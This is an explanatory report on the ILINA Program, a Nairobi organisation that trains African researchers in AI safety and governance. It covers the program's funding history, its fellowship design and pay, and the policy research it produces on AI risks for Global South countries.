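# The ILINA Program and its training of African researchers in AI safety and governance

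## How the ILINA Program began and who pays for it

The ILINA Program is a research and training organisation in Nairobi, Kenya. It runs a seminar and a paid fellowship for Africans at the start of their research careers, and its staff write on AI policy. The Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu founded and coordinates it. ILINA presents its subject as AI safety, while *Gathoni Ireri*, a short profile of one of its researchers on the technology-policy news site Tech Policy Press, calls it an AI governance organisation.

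AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. AI governance means the laws, policies and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, and research on them. The two overlap, since a lawyer who drafts a liability rule for AI developers is doing governance and may well be doing it for the sake of safety. Other safety work is technical, such as when an engineer tests whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, without working on law or policy. ILINA takes on both governance and technical fellows. Its funders often use a wider term, global catastrophic risk, which means a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI.

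Abungu has an undergraduate law degree from Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's from Harvard Law School, and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to *Cecil Abungu*, his profile page at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI studies the legal problems that advanced AI raises. Abungu is a research affiliate there and previously held a fellowship, during which Cullen O'Keefe mentored his work on how to govern AI in a way that addresses safety, security and ethical risks together. He is also affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre on threats to the survival of humanity. CSER's older profile, also titled *Cecil Abungu*, lists him as a lecturer at Strathmore as well.

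### From a student course to a yearly round

ILINA grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement, gave Abungu $5,000. *May-August 2021*, the fund managers' report on that period's grants (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), describes the money as personal compensation plus the cost of a final meeting for an effective altruism course "designed for privileged African university students". The entry does not mention AI. The fund managers listed the grant under local organising, a category they assess by talking to the applicant and reviewing the plans. It was the smallest of the seven grants in that group, the largest of which was $46,800.

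In April 2022 Open Philanthropy, a big American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $294,000 to Abungu, almost sixty times as much as the previous grant. The money was for organising a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The fellowship was intended for advanced undergraduates and recent graduates from across English-speaking Africa.

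ILINA appears to count its history from 2022. It numbers its rounds, and its 2024 call for applications to "ILINA 3.0" referred to two earlier years of seminars and fellowships. By that count, the 2021 course was a forerunner to the first round. The numbering also implies one round a year since 2022, with "ILINA 5.0" in 2026.

In 2024, seminar participants could attend in person in Nairobi or join online from elsewhere in Africa. The 2026 fellowship is remote, with occasional in-person meetups, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board.

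### From effective altruism to AI safety

ILINA's stated purpose has narrowed at each step. In 2022, Open Philanthropy described the program as a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism. Such a fellowship has no fixed subject, so participants might end up studying pandemics, AI, or the philosophical question of what people now alive owe to future generations. By 2024, ILINA was looking for people interested in animal welfare and in global catastrophic risk, particularly from AI and from developments in biology. It invited fellows to propose projects in AI governance, technical AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), animal welfare, or pandemics and biological risk.

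ILINA has since dropped animal welfare. *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas for applicants interested in governance, all of which concern AI. Biology comes up in only one of them, where the concern is that someone might misuse an AI system to cause biological harm. ILINA now describes itself as a platform for Africans to learn, do research and take action on AI safety, in a description that doesn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. The change is not quite complete, since the 2026 listing still pairs AI with global catastrophic risks.

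None of these documents explains the change, but two other things moved in the same direction over the same years. One was Abungu's own research. The older CSER profile lists his topics as developing countries' role in governing catastrophic risk from AI, algorithmic discrimination, and traditional African thought about the long-term future. The more recent LawAI profile keeps the first two but replaces the third with legal liability for highly capable AI. As his own work turned further towards AI law, he might well have turned the program the same way.

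The Open Philanthropy team behind the 2022 grant also dropped effective altruism and longtermism from its name, changing it from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. ILINA was still inviting animal welfare projects in 2024, two years after taking money from a team focused on the long-term future, so the parallel should not be taken as a sign that the funder told ILINA what to do.

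### The grants on record

The ILINA Program's largest and most recent grant was for $369,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to organisations working on humanity's long-term survival, recommended it in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). All the money in that round came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
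| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | May–August 2021 round | $5,000 | Cecil Abungu | Abungu's pay and a final meeting for an effective altruism course |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2022 | $294,000 | Cecil Abungu | Organising a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $369,000 (recommended) | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for ILINA | General support |

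ILINA has also raised money for fellows' stipends and travel on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund.

Open Philanthropy made its award to Abungu by name, but the money was for the fellowship, so it counts as program funding. In May 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also listed a $160,000 grant to Abungu, but that was for writing a book on African thought about the long-term future, not for the program. FTX went bankrupt that November, and it is unclear from the listing whether he received the money.

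ILINA ran rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the table lists a grant only for the first. The $294,000 may have covered all three, which is plausible for a program that offered each fellow $3,500 in 2024, or there may have been other funding. ILINA's annual budget is not public, so neither is the share that any one funder covers.

### How the fund arrived at $369,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund sets grant amounts through the S-Process, or "Simulation Process", rather than by committee vote. Twelve outside evaluators, called "Recommenders", took part in 2025. For each application, an evaluator specifies how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding.

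An evaluator might estimate the value of funding a fellowship as follows, using invented numbers. The first $100,000 might do a great deal of good because it would pay for a coordinator and a first group of fellows. The next $100,000 might do half as much, and anything beyond $300,000 might do very little. An evaluator with a budget to spend would fund the fellowship until the next dollar looked better spent on another applicant.

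Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he values letting each evaluator allocate more of his money. Software combines his estimates with the evaluators' by simulating many cases in which he gives them money and they spend it. The evaluators talk to each other and revise their numbers during the round, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

In 2025 the evaluators sat in three groups. Six worked on the main track, three on a "fairness" track and three on a "freedom" track; applicants could flag their work for either of the special tracks. The organisers then added an artificial thirteenth evaluator, whose valuations were an average of everybody's, with each person counting equally. An applicant's total is the sum of what the three tracks and this averaged evaluator would give. For ILINA the sum ran:

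- main track: $203,000
- fairness track: $79,000
- freedom track: $0
- averaged evaluator: $87,000

The main track supplied more than half of the money, but the fairness track's evaluators arguably favoured ILINA more strongly. They recommended only $1.8 million in all, and over 4 per cent of it went to ILINA, roughly three times its share of the main track's $14.97 million, which was about 1.4 per cent. However, the track labels are a weak guide to why anyone liked a project, because according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund the evaluators often crossed track boundaries that year.

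The freedom track's evaluators recommended nothing for ILINA, though they recommended $13.99 million in total, against an expected $2–4 million. This result is less negative than it looks, because the fund designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. A group that passes on an application adds nothing to the total but can't veto what the others give. A small organisation with a few strong supporters can therefore do well, though it might do badly before a committee that had to agree.

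The published list also shows a "Speculation Grant" of $210,000 for ILINA, an advance that the fund awards before the evaluators finish. ILINA's $369,000 total includes this advance, because the fund deducts an advance from the final recommendation when the advance is the smaller of the two. That left $159,000 to be paid.

Only nine recipients on the list had larger advances than ILINA, and many had $40,000 or less. Only applicants who receive an advance are guaranteed consideration by the evaluators. None of ILINA's money was a matching pledge, which the fund pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. However, the $369,000 is a recommendation, and the fund warns that Tallinn may not complete some grants if they prove too difficult or slow to arrange.

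The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in a further round in 2026. It planned to announce its recommendations through the autumn, with those for the main round due in September, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The 2025 recommendation is the last known large award to ILINA.

### The charity in between

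The 2025 money goes to ILINA through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a registered American charity that supports work on risks to humanity's survival. BERI is ILINA's fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and administers grants for a project that cannot conveniently receive them itself. Abungu asked in a comment on Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* how to have the money sent to "our fiscal sponsor (BERI)".

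This arrangement is common. Many organisations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list receive their grants through another charity, and BERI appears there for two more projects, including the Oxford China Policy Lab. For a donor, paying an established American charity is simpler than vetting a young organisation in Kenya, and the fund warns applicants about grants that are hard to arrange, so they have good reason to keep things simple. The arrangement also differs from 2022, when Open Philanthropy made its grant to Abungu personally. A grant that a charity holds for the program can more easily continue after he leaves than one in his own name, but it makes ILINA depend on a second organisation for access to its money.

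### Few funders, and close to one another

Of the $668,000 in the table, all but $5,000 comes from two funders. The rest comes from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had itself just received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy when Daniel and colleagues wrote their report. They expected to need large donors of that kind to close a gap of more than $3 million a year. They had also tentatively decided not to fund organisations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and meant to apply for more, though they allowed exceptions, and individuals with certain Open Philanthropy awards stayed eligible. Under such a policy, a small organisation that wins a grant from Open Philanthropy can lose its chance of one from the fund.

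This matters most when ILINA doesn't get a grant. A university department that loses a grant still has teaching income and other staff. ILINA promises stipends to a new group of fellows every year. If the evaluators in one round had been less favorable, or Tallinn had spent less, ILINA would have had to find several hundred thousand dollars from a short list of donors who read the same arguments and know many of the same people. One donor's doubts about ILINA could easily spread to the others.

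Funding can also subtly influence what an organisation chooses to work on. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. ILINA would have had a harder time persuading the fund's evaluators if it still gave animal welfare equal weight, so the funding could have rewarded its narrower focus even if nobody asked for it.

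The 2025 grant, however, is for general support, which gives ILINA more freedom over its spending than the 2022 grant did. The donors' closeness has also helped ILINA. Few funders would have backed a $5,000 student course in 2021 and then, a year later, a fellowship of nearly $300,000, based on one young legal scholar's plans. An African government or a general development charity might bring steadier money and different priorities, but the table lists neither as a funder.

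## How fellows are chosen, trained and paid, and where they go next

Part of this money goes to the Junior Research Fellowship, ILINA's paid programme for Africans who have recently finished a degree. Fellows spend about three months in a seminar phase, reading and discussing set material each week. They then spend another three or four months in a project phase, each working on a research project with a mentor. The 2024 and 2026 rounds are the best documented from application to payment. For 2025 there is a full syllabus and some guidance for applicants, but there is very little for 2022 and 2023.

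### Who can apply

The 2022 fellowship served both undergraduates and recent graduates, but by 2024 ILINA had separated the two groups. Undergraduates could apply for the seminar, and graduates for a fellowship that put them through the same seminar and then paid them to do research. In its call for that round, ILINA encouraged people to apply even if they were "slightly unsure" they would fit.

Applicants for the 2024 fellowship needed an undergraduate degree by August, at least five free hours a week for the seminar and at least twenty for the project, according to *Application Open for ILINA Fellowship 2024*, One Health and Development Initiative's repost of the terms. The degree could be in any field, and applicants did not need to have worked on AI before.

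ILINA asked more of applicants in 2026. According to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*, the governance track was for people with a background in the social sciences or humanities, and the technical track was for people with quantitative skills who could program in Python. Applicants again needed a degree by August. An AI wrote the listing, as a notice at the bottom states, so some details could be wrong. ILINA's own list of project areas confirms the governance track, and *Now* (2026), a 2026 fellow's personal page, describes a technical project. The listing is the only source for the 2026 dates and pay.

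Light entry requirements let ILINA reach people whose universities taught them nothing about AI safety, and who would lose to better-connected applicants if it selected on experience. But mentors spend more of their time on basics, and more fellows may find out halfway through that research doesn't suit them. A separate seminar eases this problem because ILINA can let undergraduates try the subject cheaply and keep its stipends for a smaller group. It seems to have kept that arrangement in 2026, since it held an online information session in February that covered how to apply for the seminar.

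### Selection by research proposal

Applicants for the fellowship propose their own projects. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a guide for applicants interested in governance, lists a few open questions, but only as starting points for applicants to develop into projects. The 2026 guidance is more demanding in places. For projects on protecting whistleblowers, the ILINA Program wanted applicants to identify a specific unresolved question, explain why existing research had not answered it, and show what would follow for the people the law protects.

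A research proposal shows how an applicant thinks, which grades do not, but it also favours people who already know the field. The timing makes this worse, because applicants have to choose a research question, the hardest part of a project, before ILINA has taught them how. In 2024 applications closed on 12 April and the seminar began in mid-June, and in the 2025 seminar the class on choosing a research question came in week 11 of 12. This matters less if fellows can change their topic later, and they may well be able to.

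In its funding appeal on Manifund, ILINA describes its fellows as people "who we carefully select", but it doesn't explain how it selects them. It is unclear whether ILINA interviews applicants, who reads the proposals, or how much a proposal counts relative to a degree. Some African fellowships disclose more about selection. *African Fellowships for Research in Indigenous and Alternative Knowledges (AFRIAK) 2026*, a selection report in a journal of the African social science council CODESRIA, describes a three-stage process and breaks down applicants by gender and nationality. It also records that the organisers removed 20 applications at the first screening, typically for reasons such as the applicant being over 35 or living outside Africa.

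### The seminar phase

The 2024 seminar ran for 12 weeks, from mid-June to late August, in Nairobi and online. The 2026 seminar ran weekly from April to June.

Abungu's 2025 syllabus, *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, is the best guide to what ILINA teaches. It lists 12 classes planned between late May and early August, nine on governing AI for safety and three on how to do research. In the first two classes, which assume almost no prior knowledge, participants watch videos on how computers work and what machine learning is, and see a practical demonstration. In the third, they discuss whether the most advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, why that would be morally bad, and whether people overstate the risk.

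The next six classes are about rules and institutions:

- the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves
- audits and tests of AI systems
- how much evidence of danger should justify stricter rules
- control over computer chips and training data
- how outsiders can get information about a system from its developer
- who should pay when AI causes harm

In the class on evidence, participants discuss whether a regulator should have to show that a system is dangerous before restricting it, or a developer should have to show that it is safe before releasing it. One set reading is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the class on liability, participants read about *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case about an airline whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares.

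This is a lot of reading for people who may also have a job. One required text in the week on audits is 78 pages long. If ILINA expected the same five hours a week as in 2024, a careful reader would have had little time left for the optional material. Abungu advised participants to read the texts themselves before asking an AI for a summary, though he was happy for them to use AI to explain unfamiliar terms.

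Little of the syllabus is about Africa. Abungu explained that the classes had no set jurisdiction but would refer most often to the United States and the European Union. A paper he wrote with colleagues on why Global South countries should care about advanced AI is optional reading. This focus makes sense because the leading companies and the most developed AI laws are mostly outside Africa, and someone who wants a job at a Western research centre has to know them. But ILINA also wants projects that advise African governments, and a fellow who chooses one will have to learn how African policymaking works during the project phase, or know it already.

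Technical fellows would get even less from these classes. Two introductory weeks on computing and machine learning don't prepare anyone to run experiments on a language model, which probably explains why ILINA required Python in 2026. ILINA may also have taught the technical track differently that year.

After most of the 2025 classes, a member of ILINA's team gave an optional talk of 30 to 40 minutes, usually about life as a researcher. Topics included moving abroad for work, loneliness, and what people give up for a career, so ILINA seems to expect some participants to leave home. The talks are cheap to run, and they might matter as much as another reading for someone who has never met a professional researcher.

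### One subject or several

ILINA was already narrowing its focus to AI in 2025, when every question in the governance guide was about AI. This focus allowed ILINA to spend nine classes on one field, and makes it easier for ILINA to find mentors and for fellows to comment on each other's drafts.

The drawback is that ILINA now has to pick the right subject before it meets the applicants. Under the broader program, a participant who found the case for AI risk unconvincing could work on animal welfare instead. The 2025 syllabus includes optional readings by sceptics, but a fellow who ends up agreeing with them has fewer other subjects to turn to.

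### The project phase

In 2024, fellows worked on their projects for at least 20 hours a week from 1 September to 30 November. In 2026, after a gap in July, the project phase ran from August to November with the same weekly minimum. Fellows worked remotely in both years.

Part-time work lets people take part who can't afford to leave a job. In May 2026 the fellow behind *Now* was also researching the surveillance of activists for Amnesty International Kenya and leading partnerships for a local Google developer group. But 20 hours a week for 13 weeks is 260 hours, or about six and a half weeks of full-time work, which is not long for a first research paper. The 2026 schedule raises this to nearly nine full-time weeks.

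Other fellowships require more of their fellows but also offer them more. In *Summer Fellowship 2025*, the AI governance research centre GovAI described its summer fellowship as full-time and in person. GovAI can sponsor visas, but applicants who need one have to stay for some time in the country where they apply. ILINA's fellows avoid this problem because they work remotely.

Remote work also saves a great deal of money. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which brings people to Cape Town for three months, costs about $20,500 per fellow, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Stipends account for 46 per cent of that, and the rest goes on things such as accommodation and research managers' salaries. But remote fellows miss benefits that are harder to measure. People who share an office overhear what others are working on, get quick answers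 to small questions, and meet visitors who may later hire them. ILINA evidently sees the problem, since it has tried to raise money for fellows to travel to conferences and work together in person.

ILINA promises every fellow individual mentoring, but the terms for 2024 and 2026 leave out who the mentors are, how often they meet fellows, and how many fellows each one has. These details matter more than most because beginners who work part-time and alone at home, on a question they chose before the seminar, depend heavily on their mentors to notice when a project is going wrong.

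### What the pay comes to

ILINA paid fellows $3,500 in 2024 and advertised $5,000 for 2026. It also sought enough funding on Manifund to pay each fellow $12,000. The table converts these sums into pay per hour of project work, excluding seminar time. It assumes that fellows work exactly 20 hours a week, that the 2026 project phase covers all of August to November, and that the $12,000 would pay for the 2026 schedule.

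| | 2024 | 2026 as advertised | 2026 at the stipend sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | $3,500 | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Project weeks | 13 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Project hours | 260 | 349 | 349 |
| Pay per project hour | about $14 (13.46) | about $14 (14.34) | about $34 |

The rise from $3,500 to $5,000 was therefore mostly payment for a longer project. Fellows who work more than the 20-hour minimum earn less per hour. Including the seminar's five hours a week for 12 weeks would lower the 2024 hourly rate to about $11.

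ILINA sought $12,000 stipends to bring its pay in line with other fellowships on catastrophic AI risk. For comparison, the Cape Town fellowship paid $3,000 a month, or $12,000 over four months, plus flights and accommodation, according to UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). But ILINA asks for only half a working week. If the Cape Town fellows work 40 hours a week, they earn about $17 an hour, so ILINA's $5,000 is already fairly close by the hour and $12,000 would be about twice as much.

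Monthly income may be the better measure, though. A fellow on $5,000 gets $1,250 a month during the project phase, and someone who supports a family on that may well need a second job. Higher pay could let fellows spend more time on their projects, or attract graduates who would otherwise work in a bank. But it would also mean fewer fellows, because $120,000 pays for 24 at $5,000 each and only ten at $12,000. ILINA should probably prefer the lower stipend if it has many good applicants and too few places. The higher one makes sense if strong applicants decline a place over money, or if fellows keep dropping out to earn more elsewhere.

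The appeal succeeded at least in part. According to a comment on the Manifund page, the project was approved, but it is unclear how much ILINA received or whether any fellow has received $12,000. The page also has a line about a three-week online fellowship in which young Africans make videos about AI safety, but this is almost certainly a different project, because the same line appears on the page for the Cape Town fellowship.

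### Where fellows go next

In its 2024 call, the ILINA Program named three further training programs that its alumni had gone on to: the GovAI research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a program run by Animal Advocacy Africa. Further training is a reasonable next step for people who had finished ILINA's program at most two years earlier. A GovAI fellowship in particular suggests that an outside organisation had judged the person promising. The AI Futures Fellowship is weaker evidence of this, because Abungu was one of its advisers, according to CSER's older profile of him.

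ILINA has since said in the Manifund appeal that it had helped talented Africans join top fellowships and work at leading AI governance organisations. It did not name the people or the organisations.

Individual careers are hard to trace, partly because ILINA's fellows, staff and seminar participants are easy to confuse. Tech Policy Press, for example, lists Gathoni Ireri as a Junior Research Scholar at ILINA and a research assistant at the University of Cape Town's AI initiative. She has a psychology degree from USIU-Africa in Nairobi and works on how policy can reduce the risk of AI manipulating people. ILINA hopes to produce careers like hers, but "Junior Research Scholar" is a staff title, and the profile doesn't mention the fellowship. Marie Iradukunda and Michelle Malonza gave talks as members of ILINA's team during the 2025 seminar, but that doesn't show whether they had been fellows.

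If some of the team were once fellows, ILINA would have trained them well enough to employ them, and paid research jobs on AI safety are presumably scarce in Africa. But hiring its own graduates with donors' money would not show that other employers want them.

### Judging the fellowship's effect

ILINA lists good destinations its fellows have reached but doesn't say how many went elsewhere, so its placement record is hard to judge. Two fellows at GovAI would be an excellent result from a group of five but a modest one from a group of fifty. ILINA is not unusual in this. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in London, also advertises the organisations its fellows have joined.

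To judge ILINA's results, an outsider would need the number of applicants and fellows in each round, the share who finished their projects, and the share who were working in the field a year or two later. ILINA gives none of these figures in its calls for applicants or its Manifund appeal. Without the number of fellows, an outsider also can't work out what ILINA spends on each one or compare it with the $20,500 in Cape Town.

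Even complete figures would not show who would have entered the field anyway. If four of ten fellows found jobs in AI governance, but three of them would have found such jobs without ILINA, the fellowship added one career. Careful selection makes this problem worse, because the applicants who look best on paper are also the most likely to succeed without help. The 2026 fellow at Amnesty was already researching the misuse of technology and might have moved into AI safety by another route, or might have needed the stipend and the mentor to do so.

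One fair way to estimate what the fellowship adds would be to compare the fellows' later careers with those of applicants whom ILINA nearly accepted, since the two groups are similar in ability and interest. Some of those applicants would find similar training elsewhere, such as the 12-week, part-time, remote fellowship for Black researchers advertised in *Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) Fellowship* (Ogar, 2025). The comparison would still be useful to donors, who need to know how much ILINA adds to the options people already have.

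The numbers would be small, however. If five of ten fellows and three of ten narrowly rejected applicants ended up in the field, chance could easily explain the difference. ILINA would have to combine several rounds, and it has now run enough to try. It could start more simply by publishing the names and current jobs of past fellows who agree to it.

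## What ILINA researches and how it expects to influence AI policy

ILINA's theory of change is roughly that it trains African researchers, they study severe AI risks, governments and international bodies learn of their findings, and policy changes as a result. ILINA describes the early steps clearly but is vague about the later ones.

In its appeal on Manifund, ILINA wrote that the money would help talented Africans learn about AI's risks to humanity's survival and "then potentially do high-impact AI x risk work in future". In its 2025 guide for applicants, it asked for research that would help governments, donors and other researchers understand these risks or decide what to do about them. It also wanted research on how to make governments in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) more concerned about these risks.

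| Step | Does ILINA state it? | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train African researchers | Yes | Fellows stay in the field and find paid work there |
| Produce research on severe AI risks | Yes | Governments fail to act partly because they lack research |
| Bring it to governments and international bodies | It states the aim but not the route | Officials have the time and interest to use it |
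| Change policy and so reduce the risk | No, this step is an inference | These governments have some influence over AI and can enforce their own rules |

The last assumption matters most, because excellent research for a government with no influence over AI would change very little.

### What poorer countries could lose

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, set out what is at stake. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They combined predictions about such systems with weaknesses that many Global South countries share, and arrived at six risks:

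- **Poverty:** companies could automate the call-centre and IT work that they now send abroad, and robots could later do the same to manufacturing.
- **War:** autonomous weapons would spare the attacker's soldiers, and foreign backers or smugglers could supply them to groups unable to build their own.
- **Repression:** a government could watch and censor its critics cheaply, using systems that wouldn't refuse orders out of conscience.
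- **Manipulation:** persuasive AI would reach people who trust technology more and have had less schooling.
- **Culture:** systems that learn mostly from Western data would spread Western values.
- **Mass death:** an AI system pursuing goals at odds with human wellbeing could kill on a huge scale, possibly to the point of extinction.

The case for the first three is fairly direct, since it rests on economic models, wars and governments that already exist. The evidence on manipulation is less direct. It combines surveys of trust in technology with studies of who believes misinformation, and neither measures what AI can persuade people to believe or do. Extinction would threaten everyone equally, so the argument there is about justice, because people would die from a technology that others built and profited from.

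Abungu and colleagues doubt that domestic rules could deal with all this. Users can get round a national block with a virtual private network, and the relevant data centres may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had yet investigated the use of AI. They advise governments to appoint expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, address it in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states.

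### Where their influence might come from

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* that some Global South countries could affect whether anyone builds dangerous AI, through computing power, data labelling, the adaptation of open models, and diplomacy. They were trying to answer the objection that a country can have a lot to lose from AI and still have no say. Few of the companies that build the most advanced AI are in the Global South, and a government in Nairobi can't give them orders.

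Their best example for computing power is India. Its fastest supercomputer ranked 75th in the world in 2023, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there. A host government could require reports of large training runs, inspect data centres at random, and make owners check who rents their machines. They concede that American regulation would probably still be the main control on American companies. Their African example is much weaker. They take 10 megawatts as the minimum for training the most capable models, and point to a 10-megawatt solar farm serving Amazon's data centre in South Africa. Leading developers now train at sites that use many times that much power.

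Data labelling is a more local issue for ILINA. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, paid labellers in Kenya around $13 to $16 a day. The paper suggests higher minimum wages, psychological support and heavier taxes on the industry, which would raise the cost of building highly capable AI. It acknowledges that rich companies might pay the extra cost. Companies might also move the work elsewhere, and since they use this method to make models safer, higher costs could lead them to cut safety training rather than build fewer models. Better pay and support for labellers may be worth having anyway, but they look like a weak way to reduce catastrophic risk.

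Abungu and colleagues argue that once a developer publishes an open model, programmers anywhere can adapt it, possibly into something more dangerous. They propose that governments require risk assessments from people who adapt the most advanced models, and that the riskiest ones need government approval before release. They concede that this requires well-resourced and efficient agencies, which they look to India and Singapore to provide. In the ranking of national AI capacity that they used, South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last, at 62nd. ILINA has since excluded Singapore from its definition of the Global South, so the technical part of the argument now depends mostly on India.

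Diplomacy is the most promising route for African countries because it doesn't depend on computers or programmers. In 2001, with HIV/AIDS spreading, African states and their allies asked the World Trade Organization to discuss how drug patents affected access to medicine. That November its members confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of patented drugs. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India insisted that rich countries should carry more of the burden, and the final agreement kept that principle.

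However, in both cases poorer countries won more freedom or lighter duties for themselves. On AI safety they would have to win stricter duties for the companies of powerful states, which is harder. They might also not want stricter duties. The paper warns that governments that come to see highly capable AI as essential for development could use the same influence to weaken international rules.

### A proposal for a regional body

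*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) advises the Africa AI Council, a new body started by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. The paper recommends that the council immediately convene a temporary working group of African experts. The group would develop a common African position on AI risks and speak for the council abroad, including at the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The paper describes Africa as excluded from that network's discussions, although Kenya was one of the network's founding members.

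The council would then set up a permanent task force to check whether AI systems used in Africa meet its safety standards, and to study how AI risks might appear in particular countries. The authors call the lack of such research a key bottleneck for African governments, and ILINA's research is based on the same assumption. They prefer a regional body because it could pool scarce experts and start sooner than national bodies, since recent plans for national AI governance have timelines of 12 or 24 months, or longer. As countries built their own safety units, the task force would become a forum for sharing knowledge.

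Wiaterek and colleagues name ILINA as one of three existing hubs that the council should consider building on. Abungu, a co-author, runs ILINA, so this reflects his hopes and is not an outside endorsement. The council is also an awkward choice of host. Its main purpose is to help African economies benefit from AI, and Wiaterek and colleagues themselves expected it to avoid heavy regulation for that reason. Four months later, Africa still had no counterpart to the AI safety institutes of countries such as Britain and Japan, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025).

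### Development and present harms

The council's priorities are common. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025) describes AI as African leaders' "single greatest opportunity to accelerate development", and many governments seem to agree. Research ICT Africa quotes a finding that only 26.8 per cent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI's safety, accuracy or reliability. AI4D's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a summary of a paper by African researchers, lists only Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as meaningfully active on AI safety.

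A health minister who is short of nurses has good reason to want AI tools now and leave catastrophic risks for later. The best reply from ILINA's side is that the tools may be unsafe where they will be used. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $50 million plan by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation to bring AI to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, so a system that passed its tests in a well-equipped hospital might fail in ways that nobody had tested for.

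*Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries*, a Brookings essay on the obstacles facing African safety researchers, recommends that they seek development money by showing how unsafe AI would damage development projects, such as when an education tool misinforms pupils. That could well work, but it would also draw researchers towards ordinary product failures and away from the catastrophes that ILINA most wants them to study.

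Other critics take AI's harms seriously but rank them differently. Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the global safety agenda increasingly measures one category of risk and overlooks others. The paper that AI4D summarises also covers lost outsourcing jobs, electronic waste and the environmental impact of data centres, and its plan of action puts human rights first.

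ILINA's researchers accept some of this. Several of the six risks in the 2024 paper are larger versions of present harms, and Abungu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that catastrophic AI was one of several important concerns and not obviously the greatest. But Ireri and colleagues deliberately leave slow harms out of their definition of severe risk. They would class 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a societal impact of AI, to be studied by other methods. This helps them focus, but it can leave harms such as lost jobs to other researchers. The disagreement matters in practice because Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, which ILINA would need to persuade.

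### The 2026 governance agenda

The ILINA Program invited governance applicants in 2026 to propose projects in seven areas:

- **African AI policymaking:** turning evidence, such as test results and data on AI's effects in Africa, into advice for African governments
- **EU AI law:** how Global South countries that borrow from the EU's AI Act should adapt it to their own goals and capacity
- **Whistleblowers:** how far existing law protects people who report dangers from AI
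- **Misuse evaluations:** hands-on tests of whether AI could help with manipulation, surveillance, or biological and chemical harm
- **Threat modelling:** mapping the ways in which AI could cause harm in the Global South
- **AI agents:** what the law should require of systems that plan and act with little supervision, and of the people behind them
- **Legal doctrine:** whether existing law can cope with large-scale harm from AI, and who should be liable

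Only the policymaking, EU law and threat modelling areas are specifically about Africa or the Global South. A fellow could write on any of the others for lawmakers in California or Brussels, so some of ILINA's influence on policy may not involve African governments.

The legal research includes specific questions about whistleblowers. Many laws protect a worker who reports a danger only if the worker had a "reasonable belief" in it. This standard is easy to apply when an accountant finds forged invoices, but harder when an engineer thinks a new model could help someone make a pathogen and half of the relevant experts agree while the other half think the fear is absurd. The engineer would lose if the court asked whether the danger was established, but would probably win if it asked whether a sensible person with the same training and evidence could have believed in the danger. The second test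 protects more people who turn out to be wrong, which companies would object to, but under the first, workers would have to stay silent until the experts agreed, which might be too late.

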